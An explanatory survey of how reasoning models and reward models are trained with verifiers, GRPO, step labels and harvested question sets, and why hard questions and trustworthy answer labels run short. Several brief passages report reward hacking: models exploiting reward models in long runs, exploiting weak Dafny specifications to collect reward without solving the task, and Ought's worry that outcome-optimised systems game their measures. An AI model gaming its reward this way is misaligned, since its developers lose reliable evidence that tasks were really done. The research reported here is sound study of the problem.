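# Scarcity of hard questions and reliable answer labels in training reasoning models and reward models

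## What a reasoning model is trained on: questions, answers and a checker

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps before answering. During pretraining, the model, a neural network, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts questions, some procedure scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

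Reinforcement learning of this sort needs questions that the model sometimes fails, since otherwise there is nothing to correct, and a trustworthy way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It is hard to have both because models soon master the questions whose answers people know, and the hardest questions often have no known answer. The same difficulty affects reward models, which developers train to score other models' work.

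### The parts, in one word problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems for studying how language models reason. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 24 to get 96 cookies, then divides by 16 to get 6 per person. Writing out the steps matters even at this level. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when it had to give the answer immediately.

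A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a question. Because the model picks each token partly at random, 16 rollouts on Beth's cookies give 16 different texts. One may do the calculation above. Another may assume Beth baked only two dozen cookies all week, divide 24 by 16 and answer 1.5. A third may add 4 and 2 and answer 6.

The outcome label records the correct final result, here the number 6, or whether a given answer is correct. A verifier is the program or procedure that checks an answer, in this case by comparing the model's final number with the label. It gives the third rollout full marks, although the reasoning is nonsense. Cobbe and colleagues noticed such cases in their data. A step label records whether one step of a solution is correct. It would identify the bad addition, but someone or something has to check the solution line by line to produce it.

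*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a verifier, rather than a learned model, decides the reward. Verifiers can check more than numerical answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same name, reports that a first version of the model was rewarded when the programs it wrote passed prepared test cases. Apart from a bonus for putting the answer in the required format, that version's reward depended only on the final result, which left the model free to reason in any way. Training a whole chain of reasoning on the reward for its final result is called end-to-end training.

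A reward model does the scoring when no such program exists or when unfinished work needs a score. An outcome reward model scores the final answer, and a process reward model scores each step. The terms have changed since the older papers. Cobbe and colleagues called their trained scorer a "verifier", which *V-STaR* (2024) classes as an outcome-supervised reward model. DeepSeek did not use reward models in its training on reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them in long runs.

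Programs make mistakes too. An exact text match would reject "6.0" for Beth's problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, checked several rule-based verifiers against human judgements of 5,556 answers, a sample that deliberately included cases on which the verifiers disagreed. Exact matching was right 75.9% of the time, and a looser match that ignored spacing and some notation was right 89.5%. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided many such errors by using a language model to rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes may check the wrong thing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on training in Dafny, a programming language whose tools prove that a program meets its specification.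 Where a specification was too weak, the model could get the reward without solving the intended task.

### One step of training

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reward model with rule-based checks and sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts per training step.

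Take Beth's problem with K = 16 rollouts. The verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for every rollout, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts are right, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, raising the probability of tokens in right solutions and lowering the probability of tokens in wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Many versions also include a KL term, which penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

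*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that, with these rewards, a right rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. A single success among 16 therefore gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Each success has more effect on training when successes are rarer, which is useful if the model has found a method and harmful if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as adding 4 and 2.

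If all 16 rollouts are right, the mean is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor.) The advantages are also zero if all 16 are wrong. Either way, the question has used 16 rollouts and contributed nothing to the update. Xin notes that the KL term can still move the model, but it does so regardless of whether the answers were right.

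This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the group mean, and other formulas behave differently. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on GSM8K, with four rollouts per question, reached 73.8% on the test problems, against 28.4% with a group-mean formula. With eight rollouts, the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%. So uniform groups do contain useful signal that standard GRPO discards, at least when groups are small. But the proof that all-wrong groups help assumes the model has some chance of answering the question correctly, and identifying an all-wrong group still requires a label.

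### How often a group comes out mixed

The pass rate p of a question is the share of a given model's rollouts on it that are correct. If the K rollouts are independent draws, all of them are right with probability p^K and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
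| 0.5 | 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

A question is effective for a given model if the model's rollouts on it include both successes and failures. With 16 rollouts, a question that the model solves half the time is practically certain to give such a mixed group. A question that it solves once in a hundred tries gives a mixed group about 15% of the time, and one that it solves once in a thousand tries about 1.6% of the time. When the pass rate is below roughly 4% or above roughly 96%, most groups are all failures or all successes.

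Real question sets produce more uniform groups, with answers all right or all wrong, than their average pass rate suggests. This is because the model gets many of the questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Xin drew eight rollouts on each of 24,998 maths questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got about 26% of its answers right. About 65% of the groups were uniform, compared with about 9% if every question had been equally hard. Nie and colleagues prove that a spread in pass rates can only increase the share of uniform groups. In one of their training runs, with four rollouts per question, 69% of the logged groups were uniform, most of them all wrong.

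The waste also occurs in larger systems. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Gnani.AI with 16 rollouts per question. A verifier scored 30% of the questions and a trained judge scored the rest. The system threw away 35–49% of the verifier-scored groups because they were uniform. About 40% of the questions in that pool were ones the model almost always solved or almost always missed. The team had to generate extra rollouts to fill its batches, and each step took more than twice as long as in a run with the judge alone. They stopped after thirty steps.

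A question is thus hard or easy only for a particular model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful to another and too easy to be useful to a third. GSM8K, for example, was hard for the GPT-3 model of 2021, which solved about a fifth of it, but is easy for the model that Gnani.AI released in 2026, which solves 94%.

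Training also raises the pass rate during a single run. *DAPO* tracked the share of questions on which every rollout was right, and it kept climbing. The system therefore discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. When the team added this step, the last of several changes, the score on AIME 2024 (a hard American school competition) rose from 42 to 50. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to go further and favour questions with pass rates near the middle of the range. It derives a lower bound on how far the best reachable model differs from the current one on a question. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it peaks at a pass rate of one half. A lower bound does not measure learning directly,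 but the paper's experiments are consistent with it. Re-measuring pass rates throughout training and keeping questions of middling difficulty beat plain GRPO with fewer than half the updates.

This kind of filtering makes better use of existing questions but does not produce new ones. A set that starts with many effective questions can run short of them before the training budget is used up.

### Reward models need the same two things

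A reward model learns from solutions labeled right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on the GSM8K problems and used it to produce 100 solutions to each one. They labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, then trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to a new problem, and the second model selected the one it rated most likely to be correct.

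If that procedure is applied to the question about Beth's cookies using a strong generator with a pass rate of 0.99, a hundred solutions contain about one mistake, so the reward model gets hardly any examples of errors. With a pass rate of 0.001, there is only about a 10% chance that the hundred include a correct solution. The wrong solutions are still usable as examples of failure, more so than in GRPO, but the reward model has no correct solution to the same question to compare them with and may learn to recognise the question instead of the error. If nobody knows the answer, the hundred solutions can't be labelled and are no use for this training.

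This need also changes as the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a reasoner that has since improved. Its method for longer training keeps updating the reward model on the reasoner's latest rollouts, with a tenth of the older data mixed in. Each update requires questions that the improved reasoner still sometimes fails, with matching labels.

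### Two shortages

Hard questions are scarce when there are too few on which the current model both succeeds and fails often enough to learn from. Reliable labels are scarce when there are too few questions for which anyone can say with confidence whether a given answer is right. Either shortage can occur without the other. A million more problems like Beth's, all with correct answer keys, would leave a strong model short of hard questions. Open problems in biology are more than hard enough, but they have no answer key.

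A shortage of hard questions or reliable answers is different from a shortage of pretraining text. DeepSeek pretrained the model underneath R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. This text needs no separate answer labels, because it already contains the next token that the model learns to predict. The *DAPO* question set, by contrast, has about 17,000 questions, each with an answer in a checked form, and more web pages would not by themselves add questions to it.

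Computing power is harder to separate out, because a small rollout budget can look like a lack of good questions. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a fixed eight rollouts per question, where a hard question yields no success and drops out while an easy one gets more attempts than it needs. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the related criticism that *DAPO*'s filter discards hard questions that more sampling could have made usable. By the formula, a question with a pass rate of 0.001 needs about 693 rollouts for an even chance of one success. A laboratory with enough computers can run that many, so some of the apparent shortage of usable questions is a shortage of compute. But no number of rollouts will produce a success at a pass rate of zero or a failure at a pass rate of one, and extra rollouts do not reveal the correct answer when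 no one knows it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists hard questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computing power as separate needs.

Hard questions and reliable answer labels become scarce together near the limits of human knowledge. Most labels exist because a person once solved the problem, so labels become harder to get as a model improves and the questions it still fails are increasingly ones that few people can solve, and later ones that nobody has solved. Having an expert check the model's answer may not help much, because in open-ended science, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes, certifying a proposed answer can be as difficult as producing one. Guessing the label is also risky, since training makes whatever it rewards more common, including wrong answers, though experiments are needed to determine how much damage wrong labels do. In some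 fields, answers that are hard to find are easier to check. For example, a proof checker can confirm a formal proof of a theorem that no one had proved before.

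## Reward models trained on human marks: GSM8K, PRM800K and transfer to harder problems

People supplied the first labels for reward models of reasoning by writing questions with known answers and, later, by marking solutions step by step. Contractors wrote the GSM8K problems, and other contractors solved them again as a check. Cobbe and colleagues could then label sampled solutions by program and train a reward model on those labels. A 6-billion-parameter model that used this reward model to choose among sampled solutions did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the written solutions.

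Labels of this kind are cheap per solution, but each new question still costs money. To test whether models had already seen the GSM8K problems, Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned 1,205 new ones in the same style, which need only the four operations of arithmetic. It paid annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 a problem, including quality checks and comparisons of difficulty, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

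Checking a solution against a reference answer does not reveal faulty reasoning such as the 4 + 2 in Beth's problem. In 2021, a person had to read each solution to produce the step labels that would reveal it.

### The case for supervising steps

In an essay published in April 2022 by Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave broader reasons for supervising steps. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system on its final results. At the other, the system works through steps that people can understand and supervise directly. For example, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions would learn from the returns on past trades, hires and product launches. A process-based adviser would learn to make decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine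 them.

The practical argument concerned tasks for which outcomes are hard or impossible to collect. A long-range forecast may take decades to resolve, a government that adopts one policy never observes what the alternative would have done, and theoretical research has no answer key. A knowledgeable person may still be able to tell whether a step in such work is sensible, so step labels might be available where outcome labels are not. Ought also worried that, in the longer term, capable systems optimised on an outcome measure would learn to game it, possibly with catastrophic results.

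The essay conceded that end-to-end training tends to work better. Human effort is also limited, and the hours that go into designing and checking a good procedure could go into specifying the desired outcome more carefully. The argument depends most on whether people can recognise a good step without knowing where it leads. If people can judge a research step only by whether the research succeeds, step labels are as scarce as outcome labels.

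### People mark the steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Even with the reference solution in view, annotators did not always agree. The researchers had a fifth of the solutions marked twice, and dropped both the annotators who agreed too little with others and the problems that annotators called ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

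Process and outcome labels led to similar rates of wrong final answers but different trace errors. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that still contain a reasoning mistake. One model started from a few examples, was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, and took a majority vote among its solutions. It had 23.5% wrong answers and a trace error of 19.8%. Another model first learned from GSM8K's written solutions and then used an outcome reward model to choose among its own solutions. It had 14.2% wrong answers and a trace error of 3.7%. So a large part of the improvement in reasoning needed no step labels, although imitating human solutions is itself a kind of process supervision. The trace errors are rough estimates, and the range for the 19.8% figure is 7.9% to 31.7%.

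OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and with harder questions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The team collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not judge, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, hence the dataset's name, PRM800K.

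The labellers' time was the expensive part, so the choice of solutions to label mattered. In a first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, they marked randomly sampled solutions. After that, the current reward model ranked many solutions to each problem, and the labellers received the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Labelling these solutions exposes errors in the reward model's scoring, whereas labelling an obvious mistake that already scores low adds little. In small-scale experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The method depends on outcome labels, however, because a program needed the right answers to pick out the wrong solutions.

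The reward model trained on PRM800K chose a correct solution for 78% of a representative subset of MATH test problems. It beat the outcome reward model, and its lead widened as the number of candidate solutions grew, according to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023). In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

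Process labels do not always beat outcome labels within mathematics either. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) found outcome labels competitive on GSM8K and better than process labels in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. One plausible reason is that the final answer gives a good deal of information about each step in a solution of two or three steps, but much less in a long one.

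PRM800K is encouraging but partial evidence for Ought's argument. It showed that human judgements of steps can train a better reward model than final answers alone. But every problem had a known answer, which the researchers used both to select solutions and to measure success. The experiment therefore did not cover the kind of work that had motivated Ought, which has no outcome to check against.

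### Step labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce step labels without human markers. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model, the completer, continues the solution from that step N times, and a program compares the N final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of answers that match. The hard label is 1 if at least one matches and 0 otherwise.

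Suppose a solution to Beth's problem begins, correctly, with 4 × 24 = 96. A weak completer writes eight continuations. Three reach the correct answer, 6, and five make a mistake in the division. The soft label is 3/8 (0.375), and the hard label is 1.

Now suppose the solution begins with 4 × 24 = 98. In two of the eight continuations the completer corrects the error, and in a third it divides 98 by 16, gets 6.125 and rounds to 6. Three of eight continuations again match the known answer, so this false step receives the same labels as the true one. The labels measure how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, which is related to whether the step is right but not the same thing.

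Extra continuations do not remove the problem. If a single continuation succeeds with probability q, and the continuations are independent, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

If the completer recovers from a false step one time in ten, the chance that the step is labelled correct is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Using too few continuations causes the opposite error. If the completer succeeds only one time in ten from a correct step in a hard problem, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labelled wrong. Shao and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. Accuracy fell as they added more, which they attribute to false positives.

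Math-Shepherd turns one outcome label into many step labels, but it has to compare every continuation with a known answer, so it can't label steps for a question whose answer nobody knows. Like GRPO, it also has trouble with very hard and very easy problems. If the completer never solves a problem, every step before the final answer gets a 0, and if it recovers from nearly any mistake, nearly every step gets a 1.

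Within those limits, the method worked well. It produced labels for about 440,000 solutions, roughly four times as much data as PRM800K. When Shao and colleagues used the reward model to train Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%. A reward model trained on the automatic labels was also better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. That comparison doesn't isolate label quality, because GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K and the test used solutions from other models.

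After the Mistral model improved, its original reward model did worse than a simple majority vote at choosing among the new solutions to MATH problems. The reward model picked a correct solution 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the majority vote.

Later methods needed less computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search for the first mistake. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If no continuation succeeds, the mistake is probably in the first half; otherwise the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained an outcome reward model in a form that can also score unfinished solutions, using about 38 times less computation than Math-Shepherd. Both methods still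 need known answers.

### What Qwen found about rollout labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team made the most thorough comparison of label sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, after disappointing results from their attempt to build a process reward model with rollout labels. They generated rollout labels for about 500,000 questions with known answers by running eight continuations from every solution step. They then trained otherwise similar reward models on these labels, on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step, and on the human labels in PRM800K.

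The evaluation used two tests, *ProcessBench* and best-of-8 selection. In *ProcessBench*, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Two of its four parts, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, contain olympiad-level problems. The F1 score on *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a model cannot score well by approving everything. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts.

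| Source of step labels | Training samples | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
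| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on school arithmetic and by far the worst on olympiad problems. The labels are fairly informative when the completer solves most problems, as it does with school arithmetic, but not when it often fails from a correct step. The automatic method is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where human markers are most expensive.

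The best-of-8 column nearly reverses the order, and none of the four reward models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. A reward model that correctly rejects such a solution gets no credit in a test that scores only the final answer. They checked right-answer solutions by hand and found that faulty steps were more common on harder problems. On the *ProcessBench* cases of this type, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8% of the time on average, and the one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time. Best-of-N tests were the only support for many earlier claims about process reward models and the main evidence for Math-Shepherd as a judge of solutions, but they provide little evidence of whether a model can find a mistake.

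The team therefore kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a reward model trained on it was as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The final models, trained on a larger filtered dataset, reached an average F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. *Athena* (2025) reports a similar benefit from agreement between two completers. Labels from the weaker one were 78.2% accurate, labels from the stronger one 83.4%, and labels on which they agreed 94.1%. The data that such filters discard may well include many of the hardest solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead let the reward model revise labels when it was confident that they were wrong, which raised average F1 by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels.

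In the Qwen study, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to check each step, scored 87.9 on *ProcessBench*, well above every model the team had trained for the purpose. This result complicates the case for specialized reward models.

### From easier problems to harder ones

The human labels in PRM800K cover only MATH problems, yet the reward model trained on them was the best in the table at judging olympiad solutions. People might therefore be able to label the problems they can mark and rely on the reward model to judge harder ones. The transfer was only partial in Qwen's test, where the PRM800K model located the first error in only about 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

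A related line of work had begun at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on true labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model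 had already learned much of the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only had to draw it out. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered only roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Weak labels contain errors, which tend to fall on the hard examples. Easy-to-hard transfer instead uses correct labels on easy examples and none on hard ones. Burns and colleagues also tested this approach on chess puzzles. They capped the difficulty rating of the training puzzles at between 800 and 1,300, depending on the run. The trained models improved on puzzles of average difficulty, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

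Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, suspected that judging solutions would carry over to harder problems better than producing them. They used the solutions and answers from MATH levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They trained a generator and a reward model on the easy levels, then used the reward model on all five levels to choose among solutions or to supply rewards.

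To choose among solutions, the researchers weighted each solution's vote by its reward-model score. This consistently beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on a 500-problem test set covering all levels, compared with 43% to 46% for plain votes over 256 solutions by similar models. In programming, a reward model trained only on introductory exercises raised the share of problems solved completely from 6.0% to 10.7% at interview level and from 1% to 3% at competition level.

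Reinforcement learning gave a weaker result on the hard levels. The table below shows the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models on those levels, with two sources of easy training data.

| Training | Hard levels, PRM800K data | Hard levels, MetaMath data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy questions, scored by their answers | 14.1% | 15.3% |
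| Then reinforcement learning on all questions, with the reward model | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Adding unlabelled hard questions and a reward model to score them let the models solve about two more of the roughly 260 hard test problems in each column. Most of the improvement was on the easy levels, where accuracy in the MetaMath runs rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. Sun and colleagues stress that their best model scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for the Math-Shepherd model trained on every level. But the Math-Shepherd model started from a different base model and was tested on the full MATH test set, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that their method is better.

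The experiment still used some labels for hard problems, because the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on a validation set covering all five difficulty levels. Even a reward model that transfers perfectly cannot choose a correct solution if the generator never writes one.

### Process reward models and transfer since 2025

Researchers have since tried to label solution steps without an answer key. *ScalePRM* (2025) produces labels without human marks or known answers by using extra computation to check solutions. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a plus after each step before a candidate error and a minus after the error, then add up the log probabilities that a language model assigns to those marks. A higher total means the location is more plausible. Scoring several solutions together makes the judgements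 more reliable, but it also produced spuriously high totals whenever all the solutions had their error at the same position, which the researchers had to correct for. They then train a reward model to pick the locations with high totals.

This reward model found first errors up to 15 points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. When a process reward model trained on true labels supplied the rewards, the reasoner soon learned to exploit it. The reasoner also exploited this reward model, but less often and less severely. For one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with this reward model gave accuracy 4 points higher than training with a verifier.

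The results are striking for a method that uses no labels, but its judgements come from what the language model learned in pretraining, so it will accept mistakes that the model judges to be correct. The training solutions also came from PRM800K, whose problems people had long since solved, so the method has not yet been shown to work on questions that no one can answer.

Outside mathematics, results depend heavily on training in the particular field. *VersaPRM* (2025) covers many academic subjects, using step labels from a language model that was given the correct answer. *BioPRM* (2026) checks laboratory protocols in biology. On its own benchmark of wrong steps, it reached an average precision (a measure of how well the scores separate wrong steps from right ones) of 84%, against 35% for *VersaPRM*. A model trained to judge steps in many subjects may therefore judge them poorly in a new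 one, which is a problem for using such models where field-specific labels are missing. Step labels mattered far less for whole protocols, where *BioPRM* scored 93.5% and an outcome reward model scored 91.8%.

Researchers still use rollout labels where a program can check the outcome. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies them to models that write software tests. The paper's researchers reviewed 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, about one in ten.

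Process reward models have a less certain place in training reasoning models. DeepSeek avoided them for R1, and *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) questions whether they are needed. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same text, that text receives the average of their advantages, so openings that lead to the right answer more often are rewarded more. This is close to what Math-Shepherd computes with its continuations, and it requires only ordinary outcome rewards.

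The case for checking steps rests more on sound reasoning than on accurate final answers. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model on GSM8K, using programs to check the arithmetic in each step and whether the final answer agreed with the steps. Final answers were about as accurate as without the checks, at 72%, but the share of correct arithmetic steps rose to 97%. Uesato and colleagues had found much the same pattern four years earlier. Newer judge models also write out their reasoning before giving a mark. *StepWiser* (2025) trains one to analyse each step this way, with labels that still come from rollouts and verified answers, and other work has extended written judgements to whole proofs.

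Weak-to-strong transfer is still mainly a research subject. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes it mathematically in small two-layer networks that learn a reward. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences and then applied to a different kind of preference data. Both its weak supervisor and the strong model that serves as the ceiling learn from true labels. Studies of how to train without true labels still need them to check whether transfer succeeded, and no such ceiling exists for questions that nobody can answer.

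## When answered questions run out: DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning without labels for individual steps, using questions whose final results a program could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these were 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The first version's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

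DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Solutions to programming problems can also be hard to check, since contest sites do not publish their tests. For 7,655 contest problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It used contestants' correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then kept the tests that wrong submissions failed. These labels therefore also depended on people having already solved the problems.

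The science questions are easy to check, but a model can guess the answers. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and 16 guesses include both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. A question the model does not understand at all therefore looks effective, and the reward goes to lucky guesses.

### Harvesting exams, competitions and forums

Other developers collected answered questions from the web, often from the same few places. NuminaMath, a widely used collection, has about 860,000 problems from Chinese school exams, olympiads, the Art of Problem Solving forum and other sources, including some machine-written sets. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) filtered most of NuminaMath and some smaller competition sets, keeping about a third of the problems.

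| Source | Before filtering | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written school problems | 153,314 | 83,215 | 54% |
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 | 23% |
| Olympiads | 150,563 | 33,485 | 22% |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | 5,740 | 19% |
| Five smaller sets | 32,751 | 18,063 | 55% |
| Total | 643,374 | 204,112 | 32% |

The filters flagged about 117,000 multiple-choice questions, 88,000 questions with several parts and 40,500 proofs, with some overlap. Albalak and colleagues rejected multiple-choice questions because they can be answered correctly by guessing, and proofs because a program cannot check them against a stored answer the way it can check a number or a formula. Roughly a fifth of the olympiad problems were proofs, so this rule removed many difficult problems. They recovered 47,010 multiple-choice questions by rewriting them without the options,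 which brought the final set to 251,122 questions.

Another filter was meant to remove problems with wrong answer keys. For most sources, the team kept a problem only if one of two Llama models produced the listed answer at least once, in 64 attempts by the smaller model or five to eight by the larger. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that this very likely also removed correctly labelled problems that were too hard for the models.

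He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, looked for harder questions, mainly in discussions on the question-and-answer site Math StackExchange. They began with 2,869,000 raw questions. They first removed those that matched or paraphrased questions in standard tests, because the raw pool contained 90% of the AIME 2024 problems. GPT-4o then rated the difficulty of the rest, and the team discarded those below level 5 on a competition scale, along with any that had no easily checked answer. They rewrote conversational questions to ask for a single number or expression. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 solved each question three times, and the team kept a question only if all three answers agreed with one another and with the source's answer, where there was one. About 95,000 questions remained, or 3.3%, to which the team added 8,000 easier ones from another set.

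The work cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and used 127,000 GPU hours. That is about $1.45 and 1.3 GPU hours per surviving question, far less than the $150 Scale AI paid for a new school arithmetic problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the questions improved from 7.7% to 20.4% on AIME 2024.

But the agreement test favours questions that are easy for R1. If R1 solves a correctly labelled problem half the time, and its attempts are independent, all three are right only 12.5% of the time, compared with 73% at a pass rate of 90%. The surviving labels are fairly trustworthy because an existing model can reproduce them, but for the same reason the set is better suited to training weaker models than to training a stronger successor to R1.

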